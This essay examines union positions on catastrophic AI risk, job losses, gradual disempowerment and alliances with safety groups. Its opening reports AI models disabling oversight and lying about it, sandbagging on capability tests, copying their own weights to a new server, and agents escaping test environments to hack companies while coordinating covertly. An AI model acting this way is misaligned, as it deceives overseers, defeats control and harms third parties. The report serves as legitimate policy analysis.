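Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, an AI system would need sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them against human control, and people would have to deploy it where it could do serious damage. The report concludes that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities. But researchers had found early signs of them in laboratory experiments:

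- Models with instructions to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about what they had done.
- Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment.
- Leading models had begun to recognise tests as tests, which makes the results a poorer guide to how they will behave in use.
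- One model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server.

Researchers had set up these situations deliberately, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

That assessment covers evidence from before December 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since then. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, reported that the best score on CyberGym had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

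That summer, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. The victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

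In this incident, agents broke into real companies, and the people supervising them had underestimated a warning weeks earlier. It was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, since OpenAI's staff could apparently have ended the test.

Evidence on misuse has grown too. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers are using AI in cyber operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is still hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop novices.

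Experts still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. Some think it will never be capable of this, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others find extinction plausible. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three kinds of risk that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. The centralisation of power, which also concerns unions, came second with 23.5%. In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), one respondent feared that people would "rule out" catastrophe "as impossible", and another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

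The word "speculative" therefore still fits human extinction, but it no longer fits everything that governments discussed at Bletchley Park.

### How certain are job losses?

Unions often cite large-scale job losses as a reason to regulate AI. That argument depends on a forecast, unlike arguments based on the present harms that the signatories listed, such as unfair profiling and dismissal by algorithm.

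The evidence on AI and jobs is mixed so far. According to Bengio and colleagues, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. Exposure means that AI could perform or assist with some of a job's tasks, so the figure is not a forecast of redundancies. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment.

Some groups have done worse than these averages suggest. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, but demand for freelance machine learning programmers had risen by 24%. American studies found that employment fell among younger workers in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. The OECD's 2026 employer survey also pointed to greater risks for people early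 in their careers.

Forecasts vary much more. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others think wages and employment could fall sharply if AI comes to do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. Better predictions of AI progress might not settle this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that even economists who assumed the same rate of progress disagreed, mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI. Some experts want governments to act before the question is settled. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that an open letter in July 2026 called for action on possible near-term economic disruption.

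Mass unemployment and loss of control are thus similar kinds of prediction, since there are early signs of both and both depend on how capable AI becomes. A union can reasonably ask governments to prepare for job losses that may never come, but it can't then dismiss warnings about frontier AI simply because they are uncertain.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

The best direct evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All participants came from an online survey panel, with samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

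Three groups of participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

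The table shows the effect of reading about existential risks. The researchers tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would appear true by chance, so they also applied a stricter significance test that corrects for this.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
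| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | No, but very close |
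| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall. Only one rating did, in the second experiment, where participants thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. This result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold after correction (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in the third experiment was between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale, so a small distraction effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. Participants also consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they had read.

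Some readers have drawn too much from this. The online essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* says the claim that existential risks distract from immediate harms "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. The questions also reminded participants of the immediate harms, making them less likely to forget them. A minister with one summit to plan or a regulator with twenty staff has to choose what to work on without a list of the alternatives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, therefore counts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question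 open for political agendas, funding and regulation, where unions were worried about distraction.

### Did unions gain when summits moved away from safety?

If talk of catastrophic risk had been crowding out labour issues, unions should have gained when governments talked less about that risk. The Paris summit offers some support for this, since France gave unions much better access than Britain had at its own summit. But unions won no lasting commitment from governments in Paris or New Delhi.

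Labour also made gains when catastrophic risk was high on the agenda. The OECD's 2024 revision of its AI Principles strengthened the language on both labour rights and dangerous systems, and G20 labour ministers agreed their strongest text for unions that July. The G20's 2026 objectives are not about catastrophic risk, yet they leave out unions. The host government's politics seems to explain these results better than the attention it paid to safety, though a handful of meetings under different hosts is not enough evidence to be sure.

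Bengio's own report is a clearer case of one subject displacing another. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics to focus on risks emerging at the frontier of AI, though they kept a section on the labour market. They meant the report to complement the UN panel's work, and the panel did cover bias and privacy that July. Unions would still have reason to complain if governments acted on Bengio's report and ignored the panel's.

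### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

AI companies have gained influence through talks on safety. They attended the Bletchley Park summit, where unions were absent, and helped shape the arrangements for testing their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they would manage risks from their most capable models. Companies write these documents themselves, and most of what they contain is voluntary.

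Some critics think the focus on existential risk also attracts investment. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that when wealthy parties in the Global North treat existential risk as most important, they intensify investment in the digital economy while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT made investors more interested in generative AI and the faster development that followed then made more people worry about existential risk.

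A company that profits from a warning may still be right. It matters more whether people with no stake in AI companies reach the same view, and many do. The UN says its panel's 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. Some may still have ties to technology companies, but the panel's report is not a company document. Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, works at the University of Montreal. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said that science "cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

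Companies also resist rules based on warnings of catastrophe. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and protected employees who reported risks. The governor vetoed it. If talk of catastrophe simply served the industry, one might have expected OpenAI to welcome the bill.

A narrower version of the unions' complaint still holds despite this objection. Companies can benefit from talking about safety while avoiding laws about it, because the talks give them a seat next to ministers and the commitments remain voluntary. Even on the philosophical analysis, executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract governments from current harms. But this is a reason for unions to demand binding safety rules, not for them to want governments to stop discussing safety.

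### Shared causes and shared remedies

A common reply to the unions' 2023 argument is that governments do not have to choose between addressing harm at work and addressing catastrophic risk, because the two share some causes. A few companies control the technology and keep important information secret, and competition pushes them to release products before anyone fully understands them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The panel's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

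Several remedies could therefore help with both:

| Remedy | Against harm at work | Against catastrophic risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | An engineer can reveal that hiring software discriminates | A researcher can report that managers ignored a dangerous test result | Someone outside the company must be able to act on the report |
| Liability | An injured worker can claim compensation | Developers have a financial reason to test more carefully | No company could pay for a global catastrophe |
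| Limits on concentrated power | Employers and unions have more than one supplier to deal with | One company's mistakes matter less | More competitors may race harder |
| Authority to stop a system | Staff can override an unfair decision | Operators can shut down a dangerous agent | People may not use it in time |
| Slower deployment | Workers have time to retrain | Researchers have time to test | Useful products arrive later |

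The OpenAI incident shows why some of these would be useful together. The on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation but chose not to. A colleague who disagreed would have needed a safe way to tell someone outside the company. Unions have relevant experience because they have long represented workers who face dismissal for reporting dangerous machinery.

The L20 asked in 2025 for authority to override automated decisions and stop high-risk systems. Bengio and colleagues list slower deployment among the measures researchers have proposed to protect workers, and frontier safety campaigners often ask for it too.

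The overlap has limits, however. A rule on how much notice warehouse workers get of their shifts does not help prevent a biological attack, and enforcing it competes for inspectors and money with work that does not help those workers, such as protecting model weights from theft. Some remedies also conflict. A union that wants to break up concentrated power might welcome open-weight models, which anyone can download, because they reduce dependence on a few large companies. A biosecurity expert might fear that same lack of company control, because developers cannot recall the models and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

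Safety campaigners have a practical reason to seek an alliance with unions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about closer harms, such as losing work. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want more public pressure on AI, so they were looking for a message that works rather than assessing which risk is more serious.

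### Gradual disempowerment

One account of catastrophic risk begins with the loss of jobs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
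2. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, competition pushes companies and states to use it. Those that refuse fall behind.
3. People then lose leverage. A strike does little damage to an employer that can carry on with AI, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.
4. These losses reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still.
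5. In the end people may be unable to change course, or even to afford food and energy, in an economy that looks prosperous. The authors think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

Workers have a large share of national income at stake. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. A future state funded by AI has been compared to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

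Sharing out the profits would not fully solve the problem, because if most people lived on payments from the state, the state would have new leverage over them. Rising pay would not be much reassurance either. In one simplified model, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers and people become unable to meet their basic needs. On this view, a union that fights for jobs is already working on a catastrophic risk, whether or not it uses the term.

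*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, raises a serious objection to the argument by pointing out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, although Bengio and colleagues consider it equally possible that AI research will speed up by 2030.

Another objection is that people have always found new work. More than 60% of jobs in 2018 were of kinds that did not exist in 1945, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move to more complex ones, whereas AI might also do the new tasks. The disagreement is about whether there will still be enough work that people do better than AI, or that customers prefer a person to do.

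Political power also has sources other than labour. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, because its institutions were already strong. These examples weaken the claim that disempowerment would follow automatically, but they don't refute it, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, and Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to run the state.

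Finally, people might notice what was happening and stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* casts doubt on this, since each attempted solution relies more on another institution that is also under pressure, and it acknowledges that nobody has a plausible plan. It proposes tracking AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Without such measurements, it would be hard to tell gradual disempowerment from an ordinary decline in union bargaining power.

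If the argument is even partly right, unions could win a right to negotiate over AI, or a legal share in the profits from it, more easily now than after employers have learned to manage without workers. Workers can still stop production by striking, and governments still need their taxes.

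## What union statements say about catastrophic risk

Unions rarely mention warnings about loss of control in their statements to governments, although these warnings could support their demand for a say over AI. In nine documents from 2019 to 2026, by bodies that represent unions at the OECD, the G20, the G7 and in Europe, the word "catastrophic" appears once, in a reference to past disasters that led to safety rules. Since late 2025, some American union leaders have called AI an existential threat, but they have mostly meant a threat to jobs and rights.

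### Five terms in nine documents

The terms are "frontier", "catastrophic", "existential", "superintelligence" and "loss of control". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task.

Three of the documents are TUAC's 2019 response to the OECD AI Principles and its statements to ministers in 2024 and 2026. The four from the G20 are the L20's 2019 priorities for the Osaka summit, its statements to leaders in 2024 and 2025, and the São Luís Declaration of 2024, which the L20 signed with three other engagement groups. The other two are the L7's *Addressing global imbalances through social justice* (2026) and the ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit* (2025), a resolution its executive committee adopted a month after the Paris summit.

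| Document | Matches | Closest wording, and what it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| TUAC on the AI Principles, 2019 | 0 | "Security risks for workers"; liability for machines that harm workers' health |
| L20 to leaders, 2019 | 0 | "Immediate global threats", a list that includes climate change and debt but not technology |
| TUAC to ministers, 2024 (chapter on AI) | 0 | "Humans in control", about software that manages workers |
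| L20 to leaders, 2024 | 0 | "New challenges" from AI at work and in society |
| C20, L20, T20 and W20, 2024 | 0 | "Globally significant risks" of AI, without a definition |
| ETUC, 2025 | 0 | "Human-in-control principle", about automated decisions at work |
| L20 to leaders, 2025 | 0 | The "unfettered rise" of AI, as a challenge to jobs, rights and privacy |
| TUAC to ministers, 2026 | 1 | "Catastrophic failures" that led to labour and safety standards |
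| L7 to leaders, 2026 | 0 | AI, mentioned once, as a cause of inequality |

The count leaves out the covers of TUAC's two ministerial statements, where a standard OECD disclaimer mentions "international frontiers", meaning borders.

Unions' summaries of other statements fit the same pattern, although a summary can omit a passing reference. TUAC's (2019) summary of its ministerial statement that year covers social protection, training and equal rights for all forms of work. The ITUC summary of what the L20 asked of labour ministers in 2023 doesn't mention AI. TUAC reports that in 2026 the L20 wanted AI rules to protect "jobs, rights, privacy and democracy".

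Unions could describe a catastrophe without using any of these five terms, so the context matters more than the count. "Control" is the most misleading word. Safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that nobody commands the software any more, whereas the unions object to how employers use software they still command. In its 2024 chapter, TUAC was worried about employers who let software set the pace of work, monitor staff or influence hiring. The ETUC wanted workers to be able to challenge and overturn automated decisions that affect them.

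The one match is in TUAC's 2026 statement, in an argument against deregulation. TUAC wrote that rules on labour, safety and the environment were often a response to "catastrophic failures that cost lives and livelihoods". Someone who wants strict rules on frontier AI could use the same history to argue that governments should act before a disaster. TUAC did not apply the point to AI, which it discussed several paragraphs later.

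The São Luís Declaration comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. In it, C20, L20, T20 and W20 recalled the Bletchley Declaration and asked the G20 to support a scientific panel on AI, similar to the UN's panel on climate change. They also called for independent oversight, external audits and public reporting by developers on the "capabilities and limitations of advanced AI models". People who worry about catastrophic risk ask for much the same things. But most of the specific harms the declaration names are of other kinds, such as discrimination, gender-based violence and damage to the environment.

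Unions could accept this language, since the L20 signed it, but think tanks or civil society groups may have proposed it. The UN has since set up a scientific panel, and the L20 could ask governments to act on the panel's findings about the reliability of AI agents. That request would be consistent with what the L20 signed in 2024.

Unions often write about one large-scale danger, the concentration of power. In 2024 TUAC warned that a "handful of operators" had near-monopoly power in the digital sector. The ETUC devoted a section of its resolution to AI monopolies and asked for stronger antitrust laws. Concentrated power is also part of the argument about gradual disempowerment, but the unions do not go nearly as far as its conclusion that people could permanently lose control of their future.

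Some demands that unions made for other reasons would also affect catastrophic risk. The ETUC condemned the European Commission's plan to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for AI. It also asked the Commission to take the precautionary principle seriously, which means acting against a serious possible harm before the evidence is complete. Liability rules and precaution could both lead developers to be more careful. But the ETUC also wanted the EU to encourage open-source models, which are harder to protect from misuse, and to invest in European AI infrastructure, which would make it possible to train more powerful models. The ETUC did not weigh these effects against the benefits it expected, such as less dependence on American and Chinese companies.

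### Why unions leave the subject out

The documents give no reason for the omission, so any explanation has to rely on indirect evidence. Unions' role in representing people at work is not enough to explain it, because the L20 also takes positions on nuclear weapons. It called for nuclear disarmament in 2024. A year later, on the 80th anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, L20 leaders urged governments to take steps towards a "universal prohibition" of nuclear weapons and to support the treaty that bans them. If the L20's mandate allows these requests, it also allows the L20 to ask governments for tests of dangerous AI models.

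Tradition may matter more than mandate in determining which catastrophic risks unions address. The L7 named peace first among the "founding values of the labour movement", and opened its statement with the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine. Nuclear disarmament fits that tradition easily. Unions would have to build a similar case for frontier AI. UNI Global Union's 2017 principles, which included a ban on an AI arms race, gave them a start, but they have made little use of it.

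The priorities of union members are a better explanation. Mills Rodrigo (2025), in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*, found that American unions mostly agreed in general terms: AI could benefit society, but workers needed a say in how employers used it. They differed according to their members' jobs:

- The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, campaigned for laws that would require a person on board self-driving trucks.
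- Actors and screenwriters won contract terms on digital copies of performers and on the use of AI in writing.
- The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in a project to train teachers to use AI, to which the companies are giving $23 million over five years.
- The electricians' union saw demand for power and computing as a "historic opportunity" to recruit.

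This is what one would expect if unions speak about AI as their members encounter it at work, but it isn't proof. The statements show what union leaders emphasise, and members may worry about other things. A survey asking members about catastrophic risk would be better evidence.

Unions also have many other subjects to cover. According to the L20 (2025) summit communiqué, delegates discussed trade conflicts, precarious work, tax, debt, wages and inequality, with AI and digitalisation as a single topic among these. The L20's statement to leaders that year refers to AI six times, mostly in one paragraph. Union officials may also feel that if they don't raise collective bargaining, nobody else will. After their meeting on AI in September 2025, T20 and L20 participants noted that labour perspectives were "largely unrepresented" in the G20 process. Scientists and AI companies, by contrast, were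 already telling governments about catastrophic risk.

A lack of expertise probably explains some of the missing detail. TUAC has one technology officer, who could hardly be expected to write proposals on testing for biological weapons risks as well as positions on algorithmic management. But a sentence supporting independent testing requires little expertise, and TUAC could draw on its seats in the OECD's expert groups. The AFL-CIO has had its own Technology Institute since 2021, but its public statements are still mainly about work. The São Luís Declaration went further than other L20 texts, possibly because think tanks contributed technical knowledge, though a broad coalition might also have chosen broader wording for political reasons.

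Unions want governments to see their demands as relevant, so the host's agenda affects what they write about. G20 governments have written about AI mostly in connection with growth, skills and development, which gave the L20 little reason to bring up human extinction. This explanation fits the OECD less well. In May 2024 its ministers adopted a clause on overriding dangerous systems, which gave TUAC an obvious chance to raise catastrophic risk, but TUAC's statement to the same meeting kept to work, inequality, market power and the environment. In 2026 the American hosts of the G20 had made AI a priority but refused to recognise the L20. The L20 therefore had no favour to lose with them, yet its demands on AI still kept to the usual subjects.

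In 2023, the ITUC, the ETUC and the AFL-CIO signed the open letter that criticised the Bletchley Park summit's focus on existential risks. This is direct evidence that they deliberately chose to call for a different balance, though they did not argue for complete silence on the subject. The ITUC helps to write the L20's statements, so at least some of the organisations behind these documents had thought about catastrophic risk. Nothing shows that officials at TUAC or the L20 later decided to keep it out of their texts. Minutes of a drafting meeting, or an interview with someone who attended, could settle whether they did.

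In 2024 TUAC saw an "urgent need for action" on generative AI even though it found the net effect on jobs "difficult to foresee", so uncertainty about the future does not explain unions' silence on catastrophic risk either.

The evidence is strongest for members' priorities and, in 2023, for deliberate choice. Of the other explanations, a narrow mandate fits the documents worst.

### What American unions mean by "existential"

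The AFL-CIO published its first principles on AI in October 2025 as part of its Workers First Initiative on AI. The federation, which then had 63 member unions and nearly 15 million workers, intended them to guide employers and lawmakers. It combined them with a national education programme and a task force of state federations that lobbies for AI laws. The tone was fairly hopeful. Mills Rodrigo quotes the AFL-CIO as describing "a path where new technology makes work better and safer", and the federation said AI could even strengthen democratic institutions if workers had a real voice.

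The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* repeatedly uses the phrase "AI safety" to mean laws that protect workers and the public from harmful uses of AI, including surveillance and production quotas set by algorithms. One of its main examples is a California bill to stop "robot-bosses" from firing people without human oversight. For AI developers, safety work often means testing whether a model could evade human control or help someone make a weapon.

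This difference also affects how the federation uses opinion polls. In 2025 it reported that about 80% of Americans wanted strong government rules on AI safety and data security. At a press conference in Sacramento in 2026, its president, Liz Shuler, told politicians to do "what 80% of Americans want" by passing guardrails and protecting working people. People who tell pollsters they want rules on AI safety may be thinking of job losses, fraud, dangerous models or all of these. The figure is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular labour law, and safety campaigners who cite such polls have the same problem.

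In the strongest statement in the 2025 announcement, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions and co-chairs the task force, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". Taken literally, that includes extinction. But she then promised that unions would stand up to technology companies that push deregulation and build "AI systems that harm workers without accountability". She did not mention loss of control, weapons or any other way AI could threaten humanity as a whole. Her statement is consistent with a belief in extinction risk, but it doesn't establish that she holds that belief, let alone that it is the AFL-CIO's position.

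| Speaker and date | Words | What is under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Lorena Gonzalez, October 2025 | "Existential threat to workers, the public and humanity" | Unclear; could include human survival |
| AFL-CIO, 2026 | "Existential risks that AI poses to workers" | Jobs, safety at work, privacy and rights |
| Randi Weingarten, April 2026 | People should be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot" | Human authority, perhaps democracy |
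| Liz Shuler, April 2026 | The AI race is "reckless and dangerous" | People who lack protection from AI |
| Liz Shuler, May 2026 | "Single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" | Jobs, dignity and the lives of individual workers |

Shuler's remarks show how much the federation's tone had changed since October. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* covered an event with Senator Bernie Sanders at which she criticised the race to advance AI "at all costs" and without protections for people. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, said that a handful of billionaires wanted all the profits. His union had said little publicly about AI up to the previous autumn, according to Mills Rodrigo.

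Shuler made her second remark in response to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. According to People's World's *AFL-CIO praises Pope Leo’s denunciation of AI’s danger* (2026), she said workers had "even died" in workplaces that used AI recklessly. She was referring to workplace deaths, not human extinction. She also said AI would be the biggest threat of a lifetime if society did not "harness it properly".

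In the same statement, Shuler praised the Pope for naming the "culture of power" behind the AI arms race. Many safety researchers also blame competition, so she can agree with them about the cause while worrying about different results. AFT president Weingarten came closest to the researchers' concern about control when she said that people should be in charge of society. But she was asking Congress and the administration to put people first, and her words could apply just as well to a chatbot that replaces a benefits office.

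The AFL-CIO wants governments to require human oversight of dismissals, protect workers from surveillance and give them a place in decisions. Someone whose main fear was extinction would probably ask for limits on training the most powerful models, or for security against their theft. The federation's interests do overlap with those of safety campaigners in its objections to "untested" AI and to shielding the industry from liability. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that speakers at the federation's convention in Minneapolis in June 2026 attacked monitoring software, digital replicas, data harvesting and discriminatory algorithms, all of which are present harms.

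### Shuler's language and TUAC's

Shuler has been president of both TUAC and the AFL-CIO since before she made these remarks, so her language could have reached the OECD through TUAC. TUAC's ministerial statement of 21 May 2026 shows no sign that it did. TUAC warned that AI could deepen inequality and posed "serious risks to workers' rights and working conditions". It used the word "race" only in connection with labour costs and standards, as in a "race to the bottom". It did not call AI development reckless or a threat to humanity.

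Timing explains part of this. TUAC's statement is dated 21 May and the Pope published his encyclical on 25 May, so Shuler's strongest remark came too late for the statement. Her April criticism of the AI race was early enough, but only by a few weeks. In March, TUAC quoted her on the American presidency of the G20, using her AFL-CIO title. She spoke then about employment disappearing from the agenda, not about AI.

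Shuler also can't decide TUAC's wording alone, because TUAC represents national centres in many countries. American unions face a federal government that is trying to stop states from regulating AI, so they have reason to use alarming language in public. Many European unions already have legal rights to consultation and are asking for additions to existing law. The ETUC's resolution starts from the position that AI is "neither good or bad for workers" and that its effects depend on who controls it. A joint text has to be acceptable to both groups. TUAC's 2027 statement to ministers will be a better test of whether the American language is spreading, because its members will have had a year to discuss it.

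### Safety groups and a labour letter

In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute and three other organisations led a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI legislation. One of the three, the Economic Policy Institute, is a Washington think tank with close links to unions. The letter went to Congress signed by forty organisations, including large unions of teachers, public employees, service workers and communications workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that two more, Oxfam America and the Future of Life Institute, had signed by 7 May.

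The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Two of the joint statement's original signatories, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also campaign for safety rules on advanced AI, so safety groups and unions were already working together before the Future of Life Institute signed the statement.

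The letter is entirely about labour and the right of states to make their own rules. It covers discrimination, privacy, surveillance and economic security, and does not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control. So the safety groups supported the unions' agenda without getting any of their own into the text. This fits the evidence from Trippenbach and colleagues that people become more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about more immediate harms such as losing work. Signing may also have been an act of goodwill, since it takes little effort to sign a letter that Congress has already received.

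Unions and safety campaigners share a practical interest in preserving states' power to regulate AI. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that was meant to block state laws on AI, and the letter's signatories wanted any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". States matter to unions because Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI at work, and to safety campaigners for a similar reason. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic harm, and the 2025 bill on dismissals by software. If Congress took away states' power to regulate AI, neither group could try again in California.

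An alliance to defend state laws could last even if its members disagree about which risks are worst. It would be harder to maintain if Congress offered one side a deal, such as strong testing rules for frontier models in exchange for a ban on state employment laws. The letter commits its signatories to oppose a federal ceiling, but not to support each other's bills.

Union signatures on the safety groups' own appeals would be stronger evidence of a common position. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. A union that signed it, or that backed the calls in autumn 2026 to slow the development of frontier AI, would be directly endorsing the concern about loss of control. A union's support for the letter to Congress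 doesn't show whether the union would do either.

Unions also work with the companies that safety groups criticise. The AFT signed the letter, and its training project depends on money from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Its president, Weingarten, has still spoken out, as in the comment about robots and chatbots. But the funding gives the AFT a reason to prefer rules on how schools and employers use AI over a halt to AI development.

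### The dispute over data centres

Sanders brought union leaders together in April because he wanted Congress to place a moratorium on AI data centres while policymakers assessed their impact. His main argument was about jobs. He asked how the country could "throw millions of people out on the street" without planning for what came next. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also supports a moratorium.

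At the AFL-CIO convention two months later, several union leaders told Axios that they did not. Building trades unions see data centres as a source of well-paid jobs and think a moratorium would hurt their members. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, said that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities needed them. But as co-chair of the AFL-CIO's AI task force, she had warned in 2025 of "digital overlords" who violate workers' privacy.

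The clearest disagreement is between Sanders and the union leaders who rejected his proposed moratorium. The evidence for a split between unions is weaker. Axios names politicians who support the moratorium but quotes no union leader in favour of it. Shuler, Fain and Weingarten appeared with Sanders and criticised the industry, but in the remarks Axios reported they asked for protections, a fair share of the profits and human control. They may have supported the moratorium, or they may have come to support a political ally and left the details to him.

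The convention avoided a public fight. In a resolution that passed easily, delegates told politicians to choose between Big Tech's profits and working people who support "responsible and careful technological change". Electricians can read this as support for building data centres under union contracts, and nurses can read it as a reason to keep untested software out of hospitals. The wording commits neither group to a position on a moratorium.

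Other union bodies combine criticism of data centres with support for building them. TUAC has complained about data centres' use of energy and water since at least 2024, and in that year's statement it suggested that companies deal with these effects partly through environmental reporting. The ETUC wants new renewable power to meet their energy demand. It also wants public money for European AI projects and European public cloud services, which would need data centres.

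A moratorium on construction differs from a pause in developing frontier AI. Under a moratorium, companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, or build new ones abroad. A pause in development could stop the largest training runs and still allow builders to finish a data centre for a hospital. A union could therefore reject Sanders's proposal and support limits on the most powerful models. But AI companies are building many data centres because they expect to train and run larger models, so a long pause would probably reduce construction work too. The building trades would then have much the same reason to oppose it.
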